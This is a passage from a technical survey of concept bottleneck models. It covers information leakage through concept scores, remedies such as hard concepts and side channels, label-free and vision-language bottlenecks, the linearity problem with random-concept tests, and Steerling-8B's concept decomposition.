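Joint training can produce such scores because they lower the total loss. Lowering the first species' score from 0.95 to 0.55 raises its concept loss from 0.05 to 0.60, or by 0.27 on average over both species. Telling the species apart lowers the class loss from 0.69, the loss from random guessing, to 0.13. The total loss therefore falls even with λ = 1, and with the λ of 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used for birds, the increase in concept loss barely affects the total.

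Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, demonstrated this on the knee X-rays by training models with only one concept. No single concept determines the grade, so these models should be poor. As a reference they also trained a predictor on the true value of that one concept. Each range covers the ten possible choices of concept:

| Training | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
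|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

A jointly trained model with one concept predicted the grade almost as well as one with ten, and far better than the true value of its concept allowed. Its single score was evidently an estimate of the grade, labelled as the concept. The sequential and independent models stayed close to the reference.

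Using bird images, Margeloiu and colleagues compared how important each concept was to the trained models and to a predictor that used the true concepts. The sequential model's importances shared 47 per cent of their variation with the predictor's, and the joint model's only 24 per cent. They also mapped the pixels that affected a concept, and the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, even with independent training. They acknowledge that such maps may be unsuited to the task. The concept labels also follow from the species, so training does little to make a network rely only on the wing.

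### Leakage without joint training

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that sequential training also leaks information. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct answer to both was always "no". A second network was then trained to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept scores. Its accuracy was 69 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected without leakage.

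The encoder was trained without information about whether digits were odd or even, so its training did not reward leakage. But its score for "is a 4" still depended on a digit's shape, since digits that looked more like a 4 scored higher. The score correlated at −0.72 with position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone was enough to classify 86 per cent of the digits.

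The concepts don't even have to mean anything. Mahinpei and colleagues cut the space of images with random planes and defined each concept as being on one side of a plane. They again predicted odd or even, for the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7:

| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes or no | Accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concepts are relevant to the class.

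A third test combined joint training with a missing concept. The class was "yes" when at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only the first two. The best possible AUC from the true values of those two concepts is 0.875, which an ordinary network achieved. The jointly trained bottleneck achieved 0.999. Each of its two scores predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a score that reflected only its own concept would have given 0.5.

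The label predictors in the digit tests had two hidden layers, so these results don't yet show how much a linear head can exploit. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, used linear heads for their "soft" bird models, which pass on scores. Their "hard" models pass on only yes or no and had a two-layer head. They counted a photograph's concepts as correct only if all 112 were:

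| Model | Head | All concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | linear | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | linear | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | linear | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | linear | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | linear | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | two layers | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in turn | two layers | 81.4% | 81.7% |

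The model trained jointly at λ = 0.1 got all the concepts right as often as the independently trained one, but its species accuracy was almost 10 percentage points higher. Sequential training also lets the head adapt to the scores, and it gained only 1.1 points over independent training, so this adaptation explains little of the difference. Most of the gain must come from how far the scores lie above or below 0.5. This is the same leak as in the wings example, here with a linear head.

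At λ = 0.01, the model got at least one concept wrong in nearly every photograph. Koh and colleagues used the same setting and reported that 3.1 per cent of concepts were wrong. Both figures can be true, since 3.1 per cent of 112 concepts is three or four mistakes per photograph on average. A low average error rate can therefore make the concepts seem more reliable than they are.

Havasi and colleagues also predicted a warning score for hospital patients from 22 concepts such as "severe fever". Lowering λ from 1 to 0.01 reduced the share of cases in which the model got every concept right from 38.7 to 32.1 per cent, without improving its prediction of the score. In both tests, the sequential and joint soft models quickly became less accurate as a simulated user corrected more concepts.

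The table overstates the hard model's advantage in concept accuracy. The hard model predicted all concepts correctly in 68.0 per cent of photographs and the soft independent model in 48.1 per cent, but leakage can't explain the difference because neither model trains its encoder on the class. The difference may come from training length, since the hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for 60. On the patient records, where both trained for 20 passes, their concept accuracies were identical.

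### Whether a linear head makes leakage worse

A linear head can create a reason to leak that a more flexible head would not. Suppose the class is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. With honest scores of 0 and 1, no linear head can compute this. It would need w₁ + b and w₂ + b to be positive and b to be negative, but then w₁ + w₂ + b is positive too, and the head says "yes" when both concepts are present. A small network could learn the rule from honest scores. With a linear head, joint training can only succeed by bending the scores:

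| Concepts present | Scores | Sum of scores − 1.25 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 and 0.05 | −1.15 | no |
| First only | 0.95 and 0.45 | 0.15 | yes |
| Second only | 0.45 and 0.95 | 0.15 | yes |
| Both | 0.55 and 0.55 | −0.15 | no |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, and the head is now right in all four cases. But the first score depends on the second concept, so neither contribution shows the effect of the concept it is labelled with. This happens even though the two concepts completely determine the class.

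A linear head is sufficient if all birds of a species share the same attributes and no two species have the same list. For each species, the head can give a weight of 1 to every attribute the species has and −1 to every attribute it lacks, with a bias of minus the number it has. The logit is then minus the number of mismatches, so the correct species scores 0 and every other species scores less. An overly simple head therefore doesn't explain the leakage in the bird models of Havasi and colleagues. The leakage more likely comes from the encoder, which can't predict every attribute from a photograph, so passing on information about the species improves classification.

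Linearity has the opposite effect with sequential training. The encoder gets no training signal from the head, so training doesn't distort its scores to suit the head, and a linear head can use only the stray patterns that a weighted sum picks up. The two-layer network in the digit test could use many more.

Experiments that change only the head are rare. Koh and colleagues ran one on the X-rays, replacing the three-layer label predictor with a linear one. Grades and concepts were about as accurate as before, but correcting concepts helped less, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. Leakage can't be the full explanation, because correction also helped less in the independent model, whose head learns only from true concepts. Perhaps the grade isn't a weighted sum of the ten concepts. Predicted concepts are so noisy (the grading error is 0.44 with them and 0.16 with true concepts) that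 a linear head's poor fit may not show in ordinary accuracy figures and may become visible only when the concepts are corrected. Koh and colleagues did not measure leakage, so the experiment leaves open whether the linear head also distorted the concept scores.

### Measuring the leak directly

More recent studies measure leakage itself but don't vary the head. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the name is misleading. The concept loss requires each score to contain its concept but doesn't exclude other information, so a score could in principle encode the entire image.

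To test this, they withheld some known properties from the concept list. They trained one classifier to predict a withheld property from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's scores. The leak is the share of the uncertainty about the property that adding the scores removes. In Shapes 3D, the task was to name an object's shape, and the concepts were its colour and size, which are little help in predicting shape. Models that passed on only yes-or-no concepts got about 30 per cent right. The ordinary concept bottleneck model got 100 per cent, even though its explanation for calling an object a cube would have been the object's colour and size.

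The scores also leaked information that was irrelevant to the task, removing 20.6 per cent of the uncertainty about the object's orientation.

Almudévar and colleagues propose the minimal concept bottleneck model as a remedy. For a yes-or-no concept, it penalises the squared distance between the score and a fixed target, 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", and adds random noise to the score. Two winged birds then both have a target of 3, and the noise hides small differences between their scores. The table gives the leak of useful withheld properties and then task accuracy, both in per cent. Concept embedding models, a popular variant, represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number.

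| Data | Standard network | Concept bottleneck | Concept embedding | Minimal, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes 3D | 45.5 / 100.0 | 18.1 / 100.0 | 15.8 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 30.1 |
| MPI3D (robot arm) | 35.0 / 100.0 | 28.1 / 99.9 | 43.2 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 24.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8 / 72.1 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 27.2 / 73.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 / 77.4 | 3.8 / 77.6 | 3.9 / 77.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |
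| Animals | 1.5 / 91.6 | 1.4 / 91.1 | 1.1 / 90.7 | 0.7 / 88.7 |

On the two artificial data sets, the penalty removed the leak and nearly all the accuracy, as expected when the concepts have little to do with the task. The results on photographs are less clear. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 3.3 points lower than with the ordinary bottleneck, but the leak hardly changed. On the bird and animal data sets, the leaks were small to begin with, and the differences are close to the variation between runs. All the label predictors had a hidden layer, so the sizes of these leaks may not carry over to linear heads.

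Measures of leakage can also disagree because they examine different things. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculates how much more information a predicted concept carries about the class than its true value does. It reports 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for concept embeddings and 0.002 for an energy-based variant, each from a single run. The energy-based model scores low only because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts. Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage in the representation itself and found that the same kind of model leaked more than an ordinary network on Shapes 3D. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) provides a way to check such measures, using artificial data in which researchers set how much the class depends on information outside the concepts.

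### What the remedies cost

**Yes-or-no concepts** remove the degrees of confidence that the wings example relies on. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), a model with soft scores classified artificial data accurately although its concepts had nothing to do with the classes, and thresholding the scores reduced its accuracy to about 50 per cent. On bird data, Havasi and colleagues' hard model was 3.2 points less accurate than the best soft model. They recovered 2.2 of those points by predicting the concepts one after another, each based on the previous ones, so that the model could learn that a bird has only one main wing colour. This took about five times as much computation. The hard models had a more flexible head than the soft model, so the loss of accuracy could be larger with a linear head.

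Restricting concepts to yes-or-no values does not stop all information leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues used 100 random concepts and still got 78.3 per cent accuracy after thresholding them, because many bits together can describe an image quite well.

**Independent training** keeps the scores but prevents the head from learning what else they contain. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that it may be the only scheme that does what concept bottlenecks are meant to do. On bird images, it scored 4.1 points lower than joint training in Koh and colleagues' test and 9.9 points lower in Havasi and colleagues' test. On X-rays, where the concepts cover the task well, it did almost as well as joint training.

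**A side channel** is a type of residual channel that gives information outside the concepts a separate path. Koh and colleagues warned that it makes corrections unreliable, because the channel may also carry the concept a user is correcting. Mahinpei and colleagues added one unlabelled factor to their model with the missing concept. The factor did not reliably capture that concept, and the labelled scores stayed impure. Havasi and colleagues had better results with up to 100 unlabelled yes-or-no factors. With part of the concept list missing, their model matched the accuracy of a leaking soft model, and corrections worked nearly as well as with the full list. This is probably because their labelled concepts were also yes-or-no, so the side channel was the main route for other information.

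The side channel can also show how much the concepts leave out. Havasi and colleagues define completeness as

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x),

where I(y; c) is the information that the concepts c give about the class y, and I(y; c, x) is what the concepts and the image give together. At C = 1 the concepts are sufficient, and a lower value warns that the named contributions are only part of the explanation. The remaining part comes from factors without names.

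**Concept embeddings** don't reliably reduce leakage. In tests by Almudévar and colleagues, they were about as accurate as ordinary bottlenecks but leaked considerably more on two of the five data sets. They also make a linear head harder to interpret. The head can still add up the contributions of a concept's whole vector, but no single number measures how strongly the concept is present.

**Disentangled encoders** are trained so that their factors match the properties that produced the data. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, 2022) defines interpretability as this match, which is also the aim of the identifiability proofs. It combines disentanglement methods with open-set recognition, which detects inputs that belong to no known class. In the digit test, this could flag an image that is neither a 4 nor a 5 before the head uses its scores. The match still depends on assumptions about how the data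 arose. The closest evidence on the loss of accuracy is CLAP's test on chest X-rays, which did not include an unconstrained network for comparison.

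## Concept bottlenecks built from vision-language models

Koh and colleagues' concept bottlenecks require a label for every concept in every training image, which few data sets have. Researchers have therefore used other models to generate these labels. A language model lists properties that distinguish each class, and a vision-language model scores every image for every property. The scoring model is usually CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. OpenAI trained the two together on captioned pictures so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. The dot product of an image's vector and a phrase's vector then measures how well a phrase such as "a red head" fits the image.

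Most of these models are post-hoc concept bottlenecks, which freeze a trained network and add a layer that computes concept scores from its features. In an early version from 2022, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou gave each concept a direction in feature space and scored each image by its position along that direction. They found the directions using either a separate set of images with concept labels or CLIP's text vectors. Using text vectors requires no concept labels but works only if the frozen network is CLIP's own image encoder.

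### How a label-free bottleneck works

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed both restrictions. Their method turns any image network into a concept bottleneck in five steps:

1. The language model GPT-3 lists the most important features for recognising each class, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.
2. Filters delete phrases of more than 30 characters, near-copies of a class name, near-copies of another concept, and phrases that CLIP matches to no training image.
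3. CLIP scores every training image for every remaining concept.
4. A linear layer learns to reproduce these scores from the features of the frozen network.
5. A sparse linear head learns to predict the class from the output of that layer.

In the fourth step, let p be the list of CLIP's scores for one concept over all training images, and q the new layer's scores for the same images. After rescaling both lists to mean zero and variance one, training maximises

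(q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖),

where the cube applies to each entry. An image three standard deviations above the mean counts as 27 and an image one standard deviation above it as 1, so the images that fit the concept best dominate the comparison. If the similarity for a concept stays below 0.45 on validation images, the method drops the concept.

The head uses the elastic-net solver of Wong and colleagues, with the penalty set to leave 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. The concept scores have mean zero, so a low score can also support a class. In one example, "a red head" contributed most to the prediction "red-headed woodpecker", and the absence of "a rosy breast" also contributed.

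Users can also repair the model by hand. In one case, the model misclassified a strainer as a poke bonnet because the score for "a hat" was 2.70. Setting that score to zero corrected the prediction. Oikarinen and colleagues made five edits to the head of their ImageNet model, changing a total of ten weights. The edits corrected 38 validation predictions but made 17 correct ones wrong.

The next table compares accuracies. The third column gives the number of features in the frozen network, and the fifth gives the accuracy of an equally sparse head on those unnamed features.

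| Data | Concepts | Features | Original network | Sparse head, no concepts | Label-free bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 1,024 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 1,024 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| Birds | 211 | 512 | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,202 | 2,048 | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 2,048 | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

The bottleneck is 2.4 to 5.0 percentage points less accurate than the original network. It beats the sparse head without concepts on three of the five data sets, so the concept layer does not seem to be the main source of the loss. On birds, it also does much better than the earlier post-hoc model, which reached 59.6 per cent even though experts chose its concepts.

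Accuracy barely depended on the choice of concepts. When Oikarinen and colleagues switched off one filter at a time, ImageNet accuracy stayed between 71.88 and 71.93 per cent in four cases out of five. In the fifth, the solver could not make the head sparse enough. They interpreted this as robustness, but it could also mean that the concepts do little to restrict the classifier.

### Why two linear layers may not form a bottleneck

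Let z be the d features of the frozen network and C the matrix of the concept layer, with one row for each of k concepts. The concept scores are Cz, and a head with weights W and constants b computes

W(Cz) + b = (WC)z + b.

The whole model is therefore a single linear classifier on the original features. Now take any other linear classifier Uz + b on those features. If the rows of C span the feature space, which requires k ≥ d, the matrix C⁺ = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ exists and satisfies C⁺C = I. Choosing W = UC⁺ gives

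W(Cz) = UC⁺Cz = Uz.

So the head can reproduce any linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) calls this the linearity problem.

For example, suppose there are two features and the best logit for "canary" is 3z₁ + z₂. A sensible concept layer might compute "yellow" as z₁ + z₂ and "long tail" as z₁ − z₂. A senseless one might compute "emperor" as 2z₁ + z₂ and "magistrate" as z₁ + z₂. In matrix form, U = (3, 1) and

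- the sensible layer has C = [[1, 1], [1, −1]], which gives W = UC⁻¹ = (2, 1);
- the senseless layer has C = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], which gives W = UC⁻¹ = (2, −1).

For an image with z = (1, 2), the results are:

| Concepts | Scores | Weights | Contributions | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow, long tail | 3 and −1 | 2 and 1 | 6 and −1 | 5 |
| emperor, magistrate | 4 and 3 | 2 and −1 | 8 and −3 | 5 |

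The logits agree for every image, so the two models have the same accuracy. When k = d, this is the invertible-map identity with C as the remixing. The accuracy would be the same whether or not "yellow" is the right name for z₁ + z₂, so it is no evidence for the name. The name may still be correct, and if the sum does track yellowness, its contribution of 6 is informative.

When there are more concepts than features, even the concepts' contributions to the logit are arbitrary. Suppose the sensible layer also computes "wings" as z₁. Since "yellow" and "long tail" add up to twice "wings", the weights (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 2) on "yellow", "long tail" and "wings" produce the same logit for every image. The first head gives "yellow" a contribution of 6, while the second gives "yellow" 3 and "long tail" 0. Which head is learned depends on the training penalty, which contains no information about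 birds.

Fewer concepts than features impose a real limit, but it can be weak. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, studied concept layers whose entries are random numbers. They proved that the average squared error in copying a classifier with weights w is at most

λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖²,

where λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The bound falls steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero at k = d. The features of real networks may also vary mainly in far fewer than d directions. In that case, as Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, far fewer than d random concepts can preserve nearly everything. If the features lie exactly in an m-dimensional subspace, m random concepts suffice.

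Among the label-free models, only those for Places365 and ImageNet have more concepts than features. Their heads are also sparse, whereas UC⁺ usually has no zeros, so those heads can't copy every linear classifier. Much of the restriction therefore comes from the limit on the number of weights, although the word "bottleneck" suggests that it comes from the concepts.

### Tests with random concepts

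Tapli and colleagues tested the argument on 100 ImageNet classes by replacing the concepts with random strings such as "hboxpfschan", or with words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law. Explanations based on these concepts would have been absurd, but the linear models still reached more than 85 per cent accuracy, close to the 88.0 per cent reached with relevant concepts from GPT-3. A linear classifier applied directly to the features reached 91.3 per cent.

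Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models at a fixed number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class. A head with 1,000 non-zero weights for 200 classes has an NEC of 5. To reach an exact NEC, they take a head with about the right number of non-zero weights from the regularisation path, then set the smallest ones to zero. With so few weights, a head can no longer undo an arbitrary mixture, so useless concepts should lower accuracy.

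The VLG-CBM paper compares its model with random layers and label-free bottlenecks. Each cell gives accuracy at an NEC of 5, followed by the average accuracy over NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

| Data and frozen network | Random | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6 / 77.5 | 84.1 / 85.4 | 88.6 / 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5 / 47.2 | 56.5 / 62.2 | 65.7 / 66.5 |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4 / 40.1 | 31.4 / 52.7 | 60.4 / 66.0 |
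| Birds, ResNet-18 trained on birds | 68.9 / 73.4 | 53.5 / 69.1 | 75.8 / 75.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5 / 62.0 | 60.3 / 67.9 | 73.2 / 74.0 |

In most rows, random concepts fall clearly behind when the budget is small. On ImageNet they trail the label-free model by 19 points at an NEC of 5 but by only 6 on average. The fourth row, which uses a network already trained on the same bird species, is an exception. There, random concepts beat the label-free bottleneck at both budgets and come within 7 points of VLG-CBM even at an NEC of 5. Such a network probably maps each species to a tight cluster, as in neural collapse, so that almost any direction separates a few species from the rest. A low NEC therefore doesn't guarantee meaningful concepts either.

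The names also add little to the label-free model's accuracy on ImageNet. With five weights per class it reached 60.3 per cent, while Norrenbrock and colleagues got 58.0 per cent from the unnamed features of a ResNet-50 with the same original accuracy.

A low NEC does make explanations more complete. Many papers show only the five most important concepts. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights per class from a label-free bird model, 49 per cent of its predictions changed. In LaBo, another bottleneck that uses CLIP scores, 81 per cent changed. In VLG-CBM, only 0.12 per cent changed, because it already had only about five weights per class.

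### Whether the scores track the named properties

The label-free method relies on CLIP to recognise concepts, which CLIP often fails to do. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that in 40 to 50 per cent of cases, CLIP gave images without a concept a higher score for it than images with the concept. This is probably because CLIP responds to what usually goes with a phrase, so a photograph of a bird may score well for "wings" even if its wings are hidden. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) describes an earlier study in which a classifier trained on CLIP's concept scores agreed with the true concepts close to 0 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent for an oracle model.

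VLG-CBM replaces CLIP's scores with the output of Grounding DINO, a detector that draws a box around whatever a phrase describes. An image gets the label "yes" for a concept if the detector draws a box with high enough confidence. VLG-CBM removes phrases that never get a box, such as "loud music". On the bird data, the detector found 97 per cent of the attributes that people had marked, but 28 per cent of its "yes" labels were wrong.

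The labels have another weakness, which Srivastava and colleagues don't discuss. For each image, they run the detector only for concepts that the language model listed for the image's class. "Red wings" can be marked present only for species whose list includes it, so the label partly encodes the species. A network can learn to predict such a label by recognising the species from features other than its wings. The concept layer is also still linear, so only the small NEC stops the head from remixing the scores.

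Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the scores more directly, using artificial images in which they knew every concept. Each image showed one object, and its class was one of 36 combinations of shape, colour and texture, such as "red striped square". Besides the usual trained head, they applied a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concept scores are right. Because this rule isn't trained, it can't compensate for scores that measure something other than their concepts.

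| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Trained head | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, a quarter replaced at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, a newer image model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

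The trained heads are almost perfect in every row, even where the concepts are badly wrong. With the fixed rule, VLG-CBM barely exceeds the 3 per cent expected from guessing. Its concept accuracy of 85 per cent may be due to most concepts being absent from any one image, so that a model that rarely reports a concept is usually right. The comparison puts VLG-CBM at a disadvantage, because Grounding DINO was trained on natural photographs and these images show geometric shapes on a white background. VLG-CBM could do much better on birds.

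The third row shows that wrong labels need not spoil a concept. If c̃ is the supplied label and c the true one, the best concept layer for the supplied labels is also the best for the true ones when

E[(c̃ − c)zⱼ] = 0 for every feature zⱼ.

The labeling errors must be uncorrelated with the features. If a model labels every stretch of water "boat", its errors correlate with the features that respond to water, and the layer learns to detect water. Random errors largely average out because they have no such pattern.

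Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking label sources by this correlation, but their results cast doubt on the ranking. Grounding DINO ranks best because its average correlation was lowest, at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, yet it did worst under the fixed rule. The size of the errors also matters.

Their check for concepts learned from a separate image collection is more convincing. It trains a classifier to tell that collection from the task's images. The more easily the classifier succeeds, the less the concept scores should carry over to the task. This measure correlated with the actual loss of concept accuracy at above 0.9 on the artificial images and above 0.85 in a test with birds. It requires no concept labels for the task.

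Other recent checks are less direct. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli and colleagues measure, before any training, whether a few concepts stand out for each image. They convert the 100 highest concept scores into probabilities and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts dominate and at most ln 100 ≈ 4.61. With the vision-language model SAIL, the entropy was 3.66 for concepts relevant to the 100 ImageNet classes and 4.50 for concepts from Roman law. With CLIP the two were nearly equal, at 4.479 and 4.480, and on birds the Roman law concepts scored better, with lower entropy, than the human-annotated attributes. Tapli and colleagues nevertheless report a clear separation across all the models.

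At a controlled NEC, *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) counts a prediction as correct only if the class is right and the concepts behind it meet three quality criteria. *PriCBMs* (2026) presents a bottleneck that recognises private content in images. Three commercial vision-language models rated its concepts from 1 to 5 for correctness and visual grounding, with average ratings of 3.61, 4.03 and 3.50. Such ratings can show that a concept doesn't suit an image, but not what made the score rise.

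*AnyBottle* (2026) recommends generating or editing images to find out, for instance, whether a concept responds to colour or to shape. It takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, which describes each image with a few active factors out of a large set, and then names the factors. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) did the same with CLIP's features, matching each factor to one of 20,000 common English words. A single word can miss a concept's limits and exceptions. Testing every factor with edited images would be impractical, so *AnyBottle* first selects the few dozen that a task needs, and it still advises that a person check the names.

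### Accuracy when the concepts have to matter

Tapli and colleagues tried to restore the bottleneck by adding a hidden layer with ReLU between the frozen features and the concept scores, so that the two stages no longer collapse into one matrix. On the 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy with relevant concepts fell from 88.0 to 82.3 per cent, and replacing those concepts with random strings lowered it by about another 25 points. The choice of concepts therefore matters in this design. But the model with random strings still classifies more than half of the images correctly, compared with 1 per cent for guessing, so much of the accuracy doesn't depend on what the concepts mean.

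Training the head to imitate the logits of a linear classifier on the original features recovered some of the lost accuracy, raising it to 85.5 per cent, against 91.3 per cent for the classifier. On Places365, the bottleneck reached 35.4 per cent and the classifier 47.3. A stronger frozen network almost closed the gap on the 100 ImageNet classes, with 96.1 per cent for the bottleneck and 96.6 for the classifier. Tapli and colleagues caution that the concept scores in these models may still leak information about the class.

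VLG-CBM loses less accuracy by keeping the linear layer and restricting the head to five weights per class. It scored 0.9 points below the original network on birds and 3.0 points below on ImageNet. These are the smallest losses among the designs with a strict limit on weights, but they are only a lower estimate of the accuracy that would be lost with truthful concepts, since the detector's labels contain many errors and partly depend on the class. The fixed-rule test would give a better estimate, but it requires true concept labels and a known rule from concepts to classes, and natural photographs seldom come with both.

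## A language model with a linear path from concepts to output

Text Bottleneck Models apply the concept bottleneck to text by having GPT-4 label texts with concepts and training a linear classifier on the labels. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun and colleagues, 2024) builds the bottleneck into the language model itself and doesn't need GPT-4 to label the texts. As in the image models, a final linear layer predicts the class from units that are each trained to represent a named concept. Sun and colleagues report that the design works on data sets of more than 500,000 texts and is as accurate as its black-box counterpart. As with images, equal accuracy doesn't show that the units represent the concepts they are named after.

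*Concept Layers* (2025) objects that this design relies on an outside language model for its concepts and is tied to one task. Guide Labs' June 2026 version of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that ChatGPT supplied concepts such as world, sport, business and technology news for the news collection AG News. These are almost the same as the collection's four classes, so a "sport" unit does little to explain why the model predicted "sport".

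Sun and colleagues also applied their design to generating text, which is harder to do with a bottleneck. The head of such a model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens (words or word pieces) at every position, and the right choice depends on grammar, spelling and names as well as the topic. The model therefore needs a very long list of concepts, a separate path for everything the list leaves out, or both. Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, has both.

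### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, on 1.35 trillion tokens. The model learned to restore tokens that were hidden at random. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 hidden tokens and first fills in the one it predicts with the highest confidence. Most language models instead generate text from left to right, one token at a time.

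For each position, a transformer (the encoder) computes a hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model would multiply h by its output matrix to get a logit for every token. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, insert a concept module between the two, which rewrites h as a sum of three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

- The known part k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ covers 33,732 labelled concepts. The activation kᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the latent factor for concept i, and the embedding Kᵢ is a learned vector with as many entries as h.
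- The unknown part û = Σ uⱼUⱼ has the same form but covers 101,196 concepts without labels, which the model discovers during training.
- The residual ε = h − k̂ − û is whatever the other two parts miss.

The output matrix has one row W_y for each token y, so the token's logit is

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y,

and the contribution of concept i is kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y). In the final model, only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones enter the sum. An explanation of one token can therefore list up to 160 contributions and a residual, far more than QPM's five features per class.

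Guide Labs adds up each concept's contributions over a short passage. When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the top concepts for a passage of the answer were "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Retail Speculative Trading", followed by "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address". The names fit the subject. But the five values add up to only about 0.05, which is small whether they are logits or shares of the total, so most of the explanation must come from something other than these five concepts.

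### How the concepts got their labels

No existing list of concepts was broad enough, so Guide Labs built one with an automated pipeline called Atlas. The language model Mistral Small 3.1 tagged 44 million short passages with phrases describing their topic, purpose and tone, which produced 14 million different tags. A clustering algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 groups. Filters removed about 17,000 incoherent groups, Mistral named the rest, and the pipeline merged near-duplicates. Typical concepts are "Infant feeding nutrition" and "Fire behavior and resistance". About 80 labels for tone and a few dozen for demographic and safety-related categories come from separate lists.

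A smaller model then labelled all 11 billion passages of the training text. These labels are noisy. Mistral rated how strongly the assigned concepts were present in new passages, giving an average of 2.94 on a scale where 2 means weakly present and 3 means moderately present. People rated matched samples from earlier stages of the pipeline about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did.

Guide Labs also ran a blind study with people. Nine annotators took part, typically three for each of 100 concepts. They saw only the words that were unusually frequent in a concept's passages and rated whether these words formed a recognisable concept. In 55 per cent of the responses they did, in 27 per cent the case was borderline, and in 17 per cent the words looked incoherent. In a second phase, eight annotators rated how well possible names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the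 names came from:

| Name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Label from Atlas | 3.98 |
| Name written by another annotator | 3.50 |
| Label of a concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| Label of a nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that the Atlas names describe their groups of passages, at least on average and for a small sample. The annotators never saw any of Steerling-8B's activations or outputs, so the result is not evidence about the model's factors.

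### What the training losses ask for

The main loss is the error in restoring hidden tokens, and three further losses shape the concept module.

The **concept loss** compares the activations with the labels. Since a label applies to a whole passage and not to a particular token, the module first computes the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…,

where k₁, k₂ and so on are the concept's activations at the hidden tokens of the passage. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The loss is the cross-entropy between this probability and the label, averaged over all known concepts. It rewards the model for detecting the concept somewhere in the passage but leaves it free to choose where.

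The **reconstruction loss** trains the unknown concepts to represent the part of h that the labels don't account for. It is the squared distance between û and h − k̂*, where k̂* is the known part computed from the true labels.

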